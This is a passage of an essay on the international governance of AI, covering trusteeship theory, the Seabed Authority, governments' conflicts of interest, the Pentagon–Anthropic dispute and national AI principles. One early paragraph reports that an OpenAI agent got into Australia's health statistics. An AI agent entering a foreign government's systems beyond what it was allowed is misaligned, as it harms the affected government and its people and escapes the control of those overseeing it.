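Eyal Benvenisti, an Israeli professor of international law, thinks governments owe something to foreigners whether or not foreigners appointed them. He set out the theory in 2013, and Benvenisti, in *AJIL Symposium*, summarises it. States make daily decisions that shape the lives of people far away, who have no real part in those decisions, either directly or through their own governments. A sovereign should therefore be a trustee of humanity as well as of its own people. He offers three grounds:

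- Peoples have a right to self-determination, meaning the power to run their own lives. If each nation exercises it with no thought for the others, all of them can end up with less of it.
- All individuals have equal moral worth, so a government must be able to justify treating foreigners differently from citizens.
- The earth belongs to everyone, so a state owes others an explanation for keeping part of it to itself.

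He deliberately draws only modest duties from these grounds. A state must take foreigners' interests into account when it makes policy, and give the people affected a voice. It must accommodate their interests when it loses nothing by doing so, and perhaps, in a catastrophe, even when it loses something. It may still put its own citizens first. The duties apply to legislatures, governments and courts, even if other states do not reciprocate.

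An OpenAI agent got into Australia's health statistics. Under Benvenisti's theory, the United States should hear Australians before it decides how companies may test such agents. It should also require companies to tell a foreign government promptly when an agent has entered that government's systems, since this would cost almost nothing. The theory would still allow the United States to reject an expensive safeguard that Australia wanted.

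All this gives a state duties towards humanity but no right to speak for it. Benvenisti says explicitly that trusteeship limits what powerful states may do and does not entitle them to intervene elsewhere. The nine founders of Forethought's proposed AGI project could not cite him to justify deciding what everyone's AI should serve, and would first have to let everyone else into the discussion.

### The critics of trusteeship

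Trusteeship has an ugly history. At the Berlin conference of 1885 the European powers divided up Africa while professing concern for the "moral and material well-being" of its inhabitants, and the League of Nations later used the idea to justify a new form of colonial rule. Several historians and legal theorists raised this history as an objection to Benvenisti. In *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2015), he replies that the history is a reason to keep the word, because a nicer one such as "stewardship" would hide the danger. People appoint trustees when they cannot know the other party's motives, so a trustee is always under suspicion and has to prove that they are serving others' interests.

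That is a good defence of the word, but it depends on who does the checking. Benvenisti looks to the kind of law that national courts use to review officials' decisions, and concedes that the international equivalent has yet to be built. Kenya, for example, cannot go to any court to make the United States show that it weighed Kenyans' interests before approving an AI model.

Christopher McCrudden, a human rights lawyer, criticizes Benvenisti's theory itself in *AJIL Symposium*. He argues that Benvenisti asserts the equal worth of individuals without explaining it, and so cannot show which duties follow from it. He also finds no historical evidence that humanity ever entrusted territory to states. His strongest objection is that the duties are not modest in scope, since they cover every decision that might harm anyone abroad. They also bind weak states as much as strong ones, so Haiti would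 owe Americans a hearing just as the United States would owe one to Haitians.

The complaint about history matters less than McCrudden suggests, because a moral argument for sharing the earth does not require that humanity ever met to share it out. The complaint about Haiti is harder to dismiss, because ministries that lack the staff to instruct their own UN delegates can't hold hearings for foreigners. Benvenisti could answer it by making a state's duties grow with its power over outsiders, and he comes close to this when he says the theory's main promise is to restrain powerful countries. In AI, that would put most of the burden on the United States and China.

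McCrudden prefers to base duties to foreigners on self-interest, promises or membership of a shared community. These are stronger grounds where they exist. But a state that has made no promises about AI, and sees no advantage in making any, would owe foreigners little on the first two grounds.

### What the Court said about trustees

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, expressed a similar idea to the theory's in a July 2025 advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. According to the text the United Nations circulated, the judges said fairness between generations expresses the idea that "present generations are trustees of humanity", with the task of preserving dignified living conditions and passing them on.

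Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, sees a "striking convergence" between the Court's opinion and his own work. He argues that the opinion supports him because it rejects the view that a sovereign is responsible only to its own people, places sovereignty inside a wider legal order, and requires states to consider others. He also thinks trusteeship can explain when a state's obligations on greenhouse gases arise, a question the Court left open.

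The Court's wording gives only limited support to the claim that a national delegate can represent humanity. The Court described generations, not governments, as trustees for people not yet born, which leaves out foreigners alive today. It also limited the trustee idea to helping judges and governments interpret existing rules. States must have due regard for future generations when they make climate policy, but this creates no separate obligation.

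Lawrence (2026), in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Future Generations*, thinks the Court avoided the question. The General Assembly had asked it expressly about future generations, but only its vice-president, Julia Sebutinde, addressed whether states owe them anything, and she thought they did. Lawrence fears that governments will state as a formality that they have considered future generations and then carry on as before. He contrasts the opinion with one from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights earlier that month, which held that states must avoid placing disproportionate burdens on future generations. Völkerrechtsblog's *Custom Entrenchment Interpretation* is more favourable to the Court and counts the trustees passage among the opinion's "jaw-dropping" paragraphs.

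Another part of the opinion supports Benvenisti better. The Court held that under customary law every state must use all reasonable means to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate and areas that belong to no country. This can require a state to assess the risks of what it does, and to notify and consult other states. These requirements are binding and close to Benvenisti's modest duties, although consulting foreign governments is not the same as hearing foreigners.

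It is much less certain whether anything similar applies to AI. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have a legal obligation to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. They treat precaution as a general principle of international law. In the climate case, the Court more cautiously listed it among the principles that guide the interpretation of other rules.

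Even if Druzin and colleagues are right that the United States and China must protect people everywhere from a catastrophe, that duty would not make either country those people's representative, just as a driver's duty to look out for pedestrians does not give the driver the right to say where they want to go.

### The seabed as a test

A delegate who takes instructions from one government can evidently still make a proposal on humanity's behalf. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed that the deep seabed beyond national waters should be the common heritage of mankind. States adopted this idea in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which gave the rights to the minerals there to mankind as a whole and created the International Seabed Authority to act for mankind. About 170 states belong to the Authority, but the United States has never ratified the convention.

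However, no member of the Authority's 36-seat Council holds its seat as a representative of mankind. Four seats go to major consumers or importers of the metals, four to the states that have invested most in seabed mining, and four to major exporters that mine the same metals on land. Six more go to developing countries with special interests, such as landlocked or island states, and the other 18 are allocated to balance the regions. Besson and Martí complain that international organisations often pick representatives for their economic or technical weight, and the twelve seats for consumers, investors and exporters fit that description.

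The voting rules also protect these interests. Under a 1994 agreement, which rich countries sought as a condition of joining, the Council must first seek consensus. If that fails, two thirds of the members voting can decide most matters of substance, unless a majority in any one of four chambers objects. The consumers, investors and exporters each form a chamber, and the developing countries in the remaining seats form the fourth. Three consumer states can therefore stop a measure that the other 33 members support.

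One voting rule favours mining. When the Authority's expert commission recommends a company's plan of work, the Council has to approve it unless two thirds of the members voting, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. Two of the four investor states can thus save a plan that everyone else on the Council opposes. But the Council can adopt the rules for commercial mining only by consensus, and after years of talks it still hasn't done so.

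Those talks look much like any other negotiation. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) reports that at the Council's meeting that month, China, which has exploration contracts, did not want the list of standards required before mining applications to keep growing. Nauru defended extending the contract of Nauru Ocean Resources, the company it sponsors. The Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 24 July 2026* (2026) describes how the need to reconcile national and regional priorities prolonged the talks on the last day. Many members do not take part at all. Only 85 attended the Assembly, where every member has a vote, and 49 were at least two years behind with their contributions.

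Some governments have nevertheless taken positions that could cost them money. Forty-six countries now want a moratorium or pause on deep-sea mining until scientists know more about the deep sea. They include Mexico, Brazil and the United Kingdom, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Britain has itself sponsored exploration contracts. Pressure from voters who care about the oceans may explain these positions just as well as concern for humankind. But the convention's wording gives these governments an argument they would not have in an ordinary trade negotiation, because their opponents have to explain how mining would benefit humankind as a whole.

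### What the United States has done on the seabed

The Authority's claim to act for everyone now faces a direct challenge. In March 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiary holds the Nauru-sponsored contract, announced that its American arm would apply to mine in international waters under US law. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, replied that any unilateral mining would violate international law. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency in charge, should decide on an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit by mid-December 2026, the company says in Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026) puts the areas claimed under the American system on a par with those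 that the Authority has licensed. (The exploration leases that Washington awarded in November, which Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, covers, are in US federal waters and raise no such problem.)

These applications cover about 80,000 square kilometres reserved for the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining arm. The Enterprise is the closest thing in this system to a working trustee for humanity, because it is meant to mine on behalf of the international community and help poorer countries take part. It has an interim director-general but does not operate any mines.

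The Authority's members have spoken more firmly than they have acted. They unanimously reaffirmed its exclusive right to regulate mining in international waters. In the same month, the Council extended Nauru Ocean Resources' contract while an inquiry into whether contractors had met their obligations was still under way. Several governments said the extension would not prejudge the inquiry. That position is legally consistent, but Earth Negotiations Bulletin also reports Greenpeace's warning that companies may take the lack of consequences as permission.

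The US representative told the Council in July that the application process included a hearing and 60 days for public comment, and that comments from abroad were welcome. Benvenisti's duty to hear foreigners requires roughly this. Conservation groups have since sued NOAA, alleging that it released none of the relevant documents for public review (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). A right to be heard is worth having, but it is much less than a share in the decision. Even if NOAA had published everything, it could still hear the whole world object and then issue the permit.

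A state that stays outside the body that speaks for humankind may still have a duty to avoid harming others. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, separates the convention's rules on who gets the minerals from its rules on pollution. He argues that the duties to prevent harm, take due care and assess environmental effects in advance are customary law and bind the United States even without membership, since clouds of sediment will drift across any boundary on a licence.

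An AI authority would start from a weaker position than the Seabed Authority did. Nobody owned the deep seabed in 1967, and no company was mining it, so governments could give it to mankind without taking it from anyone. Companies already own advanced AI models, and the states where those models are located regard them as strategic assets. If the largest economy, the United States, can bypass the Seabed Authority despite its treaty, court and clear mandate for humankind, a similar body for AI would need the United States as a member from the beginning.

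### Experts without instructions

Unlike delegates who act on their governments' instructions, members of the UN's Scientific Panel on AI serve as individuals, and no foreign ministry may tell them what to conclude. When the General Assembly appointed them, the delegate of Cyprus, speaking for the European Union and others, called their independence essential to the Panel's legitimacy.

According to the United Nations, Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee to the Panel because of the expert's alleged links with Russian institutions. The Panel had not yet met, so the Ukrainian delegate could not cite anything the expert had done there. The worry was still reasonable, because an expert who manages a state-owned bank knows what the state would prefer without written instructions.

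The Seabed Authority's rules are stricter on this point, since the convention forbids members of its expert commission from having any financial interest in seabed mining. A similar ban for the AI Panel would exclude many of the people who know most about advanced models, because they work for AI companies or own shares in them. Publishing every member's declared interests would be a better remedy.

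Even if the experts were fully independent of governments, they would not be representatives, because they would also be independent of everyone else and no voter could remove them. Besson and Martí accept that expertise helps people make good rules, but argue that it cannot settle whom the rule-makers should answer to. The Panel can tell governments whether developers can reliably train a model to refuse certain requests, but its members have no better claim than a delegate to say, on humanity's behalf, whether a model should refuse requests for petitions.

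### What would settle the point

Researchers could test part of this dispute by asking people in many countries the same question shortly before a UN vote, for instance whether an AI model should help with a lawful petition, and comparing the answers with how each government voted. If the votes matched majority opinion about as often in autocracies as in democracies, the case against unelected governments would be much weaker. Pollsters would struggle to get honest answers in Eritrea, however. Governments could help by publishing their delegates' instructions, which would show whether a mismatch came from those instructions or arose during the negotiations. The talks in New York in May 2027 would be a good time to start.

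Seabed mining may soon provide evidence of whether states act as trustees for humanity. If NOAA grants the permit, other governments will have to decide whether their companies may process or buy the metals. A government that refused, at some cost to its own industry, would be acting as a trustee for people outside its borders. If most governments allowed it, states would appear to keep their promise to act for humankind only when it costs them little.

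No survey or permit can settle whether representation requires control. A government might predict its people's wishes perfectly and still give them no way to correct it if it ever got one wrong. Besson and Martí would say that such a government does not represent its people. Someone who cares only about getting the wishes right could disagree, but would have no reason to prefer a delegate to an accurate opinion poll.

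## Governments' own stakes in AI as a conflict of interest

Besson and Martí would object to a government that its people cannot correct, even one with nothing to gain from AI. Most governments do stand to gain, because they buy AI for their armies, put public money into AI companies, and employ police and censors who could use it. These interests give them reasons to choose the wrong purposes for AI, even when they know what their people want.

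In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), the political scientist Dennis Thompson gave what became the standard definition in medicine. A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as money, tends to unduly influence someone's judgement about a primary one, such as a patient's health. Whether a conflict exists depends on the person's situation, regardless of what they go on to do. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict when hearing that company's case, even if the judge rules correctly, because observers cannot tell whether the shares influenced the ruling.

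A government has a conflict of interest when its own interests differ from those of the people it speaks for, including its own citizens. This is different from ordinary national bias: Kenya's delegate is supposed to put Kenyans first, and the other delegates know it and allow for it. In a joint decision, national biases partly cancel out, since what favours Kenya often disadvantages Brazil. Interests that all governments share, such as keeping outsiders away from their intelligence services, don't cancel out however many delegations take part.

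### Four roles in AI

A government is first of all a regulator, the role in which its duty to the public is clearest. China's 2023 rules and the European Union's AI Act are examples of AI regulation. A government's three other roles can all affect how it regulates.

Many governments also use AI for military purposes. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Military use can serve a government's duty to protect its citizens, but it becomes a secondary interest when a ministry wants the freedom to use AI in ways that those citizens would not choose to allow.

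Some governments invest in the AI industry or promote it. The US government agreed in August 2025 to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. China set up a state fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) for AI in early 2025, and MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI. A government that owns part of a company loses money if its own regulators slow that company down.

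Finally, AI can help every government keep its political power. A government faces fewer organised opponents if the models its citizens use won't help them organise. The Chinese-developed models that Liu and colleagues tested mostly wouldn't help people organise when the requests concerned China. AI can also read far more private messages than police officers could.

### Where AI rules stop

Governments have left much of their own military and security work out of the rules they wrote for AI. The EU AI Act covers most AI systems that companies sell or organisations use in the EU, but *Article 2* makes an exception for security. So does the AI treaty that the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened for signature in Vilnius. The UN General Assembly's American-led resolution of March 2024, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy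 artificial intelligence systems* (2024), covers only non-military AI.

| Text | Wording of the limit | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | None |
| Council of Europe, on security | A country "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities "related to" protecting its national security interests | The activities must be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions |
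| Council of Europe, on defence | "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention" | None |
| UN General Assembly | Covers only AI "in the non-military domain" | None, but the resolution binds nobody |

The word "exclusively" makes the EU's exception fairly narrow. If a company sells the same face-recognition system to an intelligence service and a city police force, the system still has to meet the Act's requirements. The treaty's phrase "related to" is much looser, since nearly everything a security service does relates to national security. The treaty does let countries apply its rules to security work if they choose, though an EU legal text on EU Monitor describes this work as simply excluded. The UN resolution leaves out only military AI, so it seems to cover civilian spy agencies.

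Suppose a police force uses AI to search private messages for the organisers of a petition. The EU's AI Act applies if this is law enforcement, but perhaps not if the interior minister calls it national security. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* notes that national security is hard to distinguish from public security in practice, and suggests that other laws may limit the exception. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2020 that a government can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security, so judges can review the minister's claim. The Council of Europe's treaty is weaker on this point. Its preamble opposes using AI for arbitrary surveillance and censorship, but governments that do these things usually justify them as security.

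The exclusions have more innocent explanations. The EU AI Act's *Recital 24* notes that the EU's treaties leave national security to its members and that international law already governs defence. The Council of Europe's founding statute excluded national defence from its work in 1949, long before AI was a policy concern. Governments do discuss military AI elsewhere. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject in December 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). That resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, leaves out civilian AI in turn.

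These explanations make it less likely that governments invented the exclusions to protect their AI programmes. But governments also wrote the EU's treaties and the 1949 statute. These older texts suggest that states have long wanted to keep outsiders away from their armies and spies, and that they applied this preference to AI.

### Two governments' rules for political answers

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China, including foreign companies. Providers must restrict content that threatens the state or social stability, and they must uphold core socialist values, an official list of twelve that includes democracy, freedom and patriotism.

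A developer couldn't tell from the list of values alone what to do about a petition, so officials fill in the detail through tests. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers had to assemble at least 2,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. A model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions in one set and no more than 5% of those in a second set, which included questions about China's political system. A developer therefore has to train the model to give political answers that officials would accept, rather than to avoid politics altogether. This comes close to letting the state set part of the alignment target.

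President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should give accurate answers and admit uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it should not slant its answers towards ideological dogmas, and the order's one example is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. Agencies may make exceptions for national security systems.

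The Chinese rule is much broader than the American order. It applies to any company that serves the Chinese public, whereas a company can avoid the American order by giving up federal business and still sell the public any model it likes. The American order also doesn't stop a model from criticising the government or helping with a petition. Its weakness is that officials who answer to the president decide which answers are neutral, and the only dogma it names is one the president associates with his opponents. A Democratic president could keep the order and replace that dogma with a different one.

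### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic nearly lost much more than the government's business when it declined the Pentagon's terms in February 2026. The American order is based on the assumption that a company can decline such terms and lose only that business.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had already loosened its rules for defence customers. These customers could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

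Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A clause promising only lawful use protects people from such surveillance only as well as the law does. The government that asked for the clause has a conflict of interest because it helps write the law and is the first to decide what the law permits.

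Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, replied that the president and the American people should decide what their armed forces do, not "unelected tech executives". His under secretary, Emil Michael, feared that Anthropic might interfere with its software during an operation. He said the company had offered exceptions to its two rules only if officers called for permission in real time. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in an operation abroad. Media reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

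Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the Pentagon's case more soberly. He writes that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about a tool the armed forces depend on. Thayer also filed a brief on the government's side, but his argument is still serious, because Anthropic is unelected and Congress can restrict autonomous weapons if voters want it to.

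On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it, even on unrelated work. The government formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

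Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. The 2010 law before her concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she found no sign that Anthropic was one. The company could not view, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon was running it. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei a draft contract with the words "we are very close here". Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but concluded that it had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it.

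On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That designation rests on a broader law from 2018, which covers manipulation of a product by "any person". The majority held that Anthropic's good intentions made no difference, and that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, which Anthropic would shape through training. It also did not think the Pentagon was punishing speech, since the Pentagon had tolerated the company's advocacy for years and acted only when negotiations broke down, according to the ruling as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had deceptive and subversive acts in mind, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement"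 of limits the government dislikes.

The two courts disagree about why the government acted, but they disagree less about the law than their rulings suggest, since the D.C. judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. Lin's account better explains Hegseth's ban on unrelated business, which a contract dispute gave him no reason to impose, while the D.C. majority's account better explains the timing. In October Anthropic asked the full D.C. court to rehear the case, objecting that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks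 the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The D.C. ruling could affect more than one company's contracts. The restrictions that the judges described include the constitution that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. If a built-in restriction can count as a supply chain risk whatever its purpose, a defence supplier that trained its models on values agreed at the UN would risk the same label whenever the Pentagon disliked the result.

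Neither side spoke for humanity. Anthropic's rule on surveillance protected Americans, and its defence policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence. Nobody in the negotiations represented someone in Nairobi whose messages the software might read.

### Export controls

Governments also decide which AI technology people in other countries may have. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would restrict installing certain models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. It exempts technology that is already public, such as open-source models. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Exporters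 have to register in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

Kenya could keep using Chinese models under these rules, but it might find it harder to run the most advanced ones on its own servers, where no foreign company could switch them off. China's delegate told the UN in February that helping countries build such capacity was a core issue. The exemption for open-source models makes the rules easier to reconcile with that statement, as long as Chinese companies keep releasing their best models openly.

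The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, citing national security. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. This is close to a textbook conflict of interest, because the government that judges whether a sale is safe earns money only if it approves the sale. Both governments may sincerely believe in their security reasons, but outside countries such as Kenya may find it hard to tell a control that prevents misuse from one that protects a national lead.

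### From conflict to disqualification

Governments' large stakes in AI do not necessarily disqualify them from saying what it should serve, since anyone who replaced them would probably have a stake too. Critics sometimes argue that a government with an army and an AI industry should step aside, as a judge must in a case involving a company whose shares the judge owns. But the judge can step aside because another judge without shares can take over. In 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled on federal judges' pay although every justice had a financial interest in the answer, because any other federal judge would have had the same interest.

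Companies are not disinterested replacements for governments. Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic estimated in court that its refusal put contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more at risk. That is some evidence of principle, though a reputation for caution also has commercial value. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, so people inside an AI company do not always share its interests.

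Another reply is that governments with opposing interests will expose each other. China reliably criticises American military AI, and the United States reliably criticises Chinese censorship. This is an advantage of deciding things among many states, and it works well for chips, trade and weapons. It works badly for surveillance because few governments want inspectors looking at how their own security services use AI.

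Voters can also remove an elected government that puts its own interests first. But they need to know what it is doing, and much military and intelligence work is secret. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised such concerns. If Anthropic had signed too, Americans would have heard much less about the surveillance question. Elections also don't protect foreigners, who can't vote in them, or people in countries like Eritrea, which doesn't hold national elections.

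The conflict of interest therefore does not justify disqualifying governments entirely, but it still matters. It is most serious on petitions and surveillance, where a government's stake is large and often opposed to its people's. Governments should be heard on such questions but should not make the final decision.

### Recusal, disclosure and review

Recusal, or stepping aside, is the usual remedy when a judge has a conflict of interest. Under a similar rule in the UN Charter, a Security Council member that is party to a dispute must abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, though members have seldom applied the rule in recent decades. Recusal would not help much with AI and surveillance, because nearly every government would have to step aside. It could work on narrower matters. For instance, a state that owns part of an AI company could stay out of a decision about that company's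 safety record.

An easier remedy is disclosure. Before the talks in New York in May 2027, each government could publish its shares in AI companies, its main military AI contracts and any rules it imposes on models' political answers. Candidates for the UN's Scientific Panel already have to disclose their interests, and it would be odd to ask less of the governments that appoint them. Disclosure would help others judge how much to discount what a government says, but it would not reduce the government's interest, and the most important contracts are likely to be secret.

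Independent review has the best record. Lin could examine the Pentagon's emails and compare them with its public reasons. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021 that Britain's mass interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, partly because no body independent of the government had authorised it. That court gives some force to the Council of Europe treaty's condition that security activities must respect human rights. However, no comparable court has worldwide jurisdiction, and the D.C. ruling shows that judges may defer to a government where its stake is largest.

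Better drafting would also help. Other treaties could exempt only AI used "exclusively" for national security, as the EU does, instead of any use "related to" it, and let a court make the final decision on whether a use really concerns national security.

### Testing whether stakes drive positions

Researchers could test for self-interest by comparing governments with different stakes in AI. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has no large AI company. If it supports the same military and security exclusions as the United States and France, legal habit probably explains the exclusions better than self-interest. If support for the exclusions rises with military spending on AI, the charge of self-interest becomes much stronger.

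Researchers could also test for this conflict of interest by comparing parties' positions on AI rules before and after they take office. Opposition parties often criticise surveillance and then defend it once they govern. If parties regularly changed their positions on AI rules after taking power, while the public's needs stayed the same, the most likely cause would be the interests that come with governing. Access to secret information could also explain the change, so researchers would need to check whether parties also moved on questions where ministers learn little that the public doesn't know, such as whether an AI model should help with a petition against them.

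## How far national principles for AI agree

Even if every government disclosed its stakes in AI and argued in good faith, together they could interpret humanity's interests only if they shared some idea of what those interests are. Nearly every government has endorsed at least one statement of principles for AI, and the statements are much alike. But people need an interpreter when principles are unclear or conflict, so a common list is useful only if governments also agree on what the principles mean and which take priority.

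### Four joint texts

Governments first agreed on principles for AI in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Its five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being, the rule of law and human rights (with fairness and privacy), transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. The OECD's 36 members adopted it together with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). *AI Watch*, a guide to AI regulation by the law firm White & Case, counted 46 governments by July 2021. A month after the adoption, the leaders of the G20, including those of China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's, under which developers should respect "democratic values".

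UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, reached more countries in November 2021, when its 193 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The Recommendation puts human rights and dignity first among its values, and one unusually concrete provision rules out using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The United States was not a member at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

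In Paris, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) called for AI that is "human rights based" as well as "safe, secure and trustworthy". The published list of signatories includes 57 states, among them China and India. The United States and Britain refused to sign. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, a British spokesperson complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on the harder questions of national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its stress on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. DW (2025) reported that Vice President JD Vance also warned against "excessive regulation" at the summit.

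A year later both governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries that endorsed it, including Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Fifty of the 90 had also signed in Paris. Seven Paris signatories are not on the list, including Nigeria, South Africa and Uruguay.

| Text | States behind it | Human rights | Safety | Notable absences |
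|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2019 | 46 by 2021 | One of the five principles, with fairness and privacy | One of the five principles, with robustness and security | China and Russia, though both welcomed the G20 version |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | 193 | First among its values | A principle, with security | United States |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 57 | "Human rights based" | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" | United States, Britain |
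| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 | No reference | No reference | Nigeria, South Africa |

None of the four texts is binding, and the Delhi text especially stresses this by using the word "voluntary" ten times. It replaces the Paris statement's "safe, secure and trustworthy" with "secure, trustworthy and robust", and leaves out most of what the Americans had objected to. Britain's change of mind is harder to explain, because the Delhi text contains even less on global governance and only a short passage on security.

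UNESCO's Recommendation has far more content than the Delhi text and twice as many states behind it, so wider support does not necessarily mean less content. The American position probably explains the Delhi text's thin content better than the number of signatories does. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reads the American endorsement as a sign that the United States may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global structures. India also wanted the summit to focus on spreading AI and using it for development, so human rights and safety may have been absent without anyone removing them to please the Americans. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* (2026) complains that the summits have produced "soft governance instruments" while governments and industry drew closer together, and calls for binding prohibitions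 instead.

### Counting principles

In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 sets of AI guidelines from governments, companies and other bodies, coded the values in each by hand, and grouped them into eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84, justice and fairness in 68, and no principle appeared in all of them. They also found that the documents gave substantially different interpretations of the principles, reasons for their importance and plans for applying them. A 2023 review of 200 documents by Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues found that much the same principles were the most common.

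These studies are now mainly of historical interest, and they are weak evidence about states because companies and associations wrote many of the documents. The coding also hides some of the most important differences. Jobin and her colleagues put safety and security under one heading, the avoidance of harm, so their count would not have shown the change of wording between Paris and Delhi.

By June 2026, seven years after the first joint principles, there were many more policies to compare. The OECD's evidence to the organisers of the Geneva Dialogue (OECD 2026) describes a government-checked database of more than 2,200 AI policy initiatives from over 88 jurisdictions and organisations. It also reports that definitions, risk categories and reporting requirements remain fragmented, which raises costs for developers who work across borders.

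### Safety in London, Washington and Beijing

Safety is a useful word to compare across countries because hardly anyone opposes it. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, Britain, the United States and China all signed a declaration calling for safe AI.

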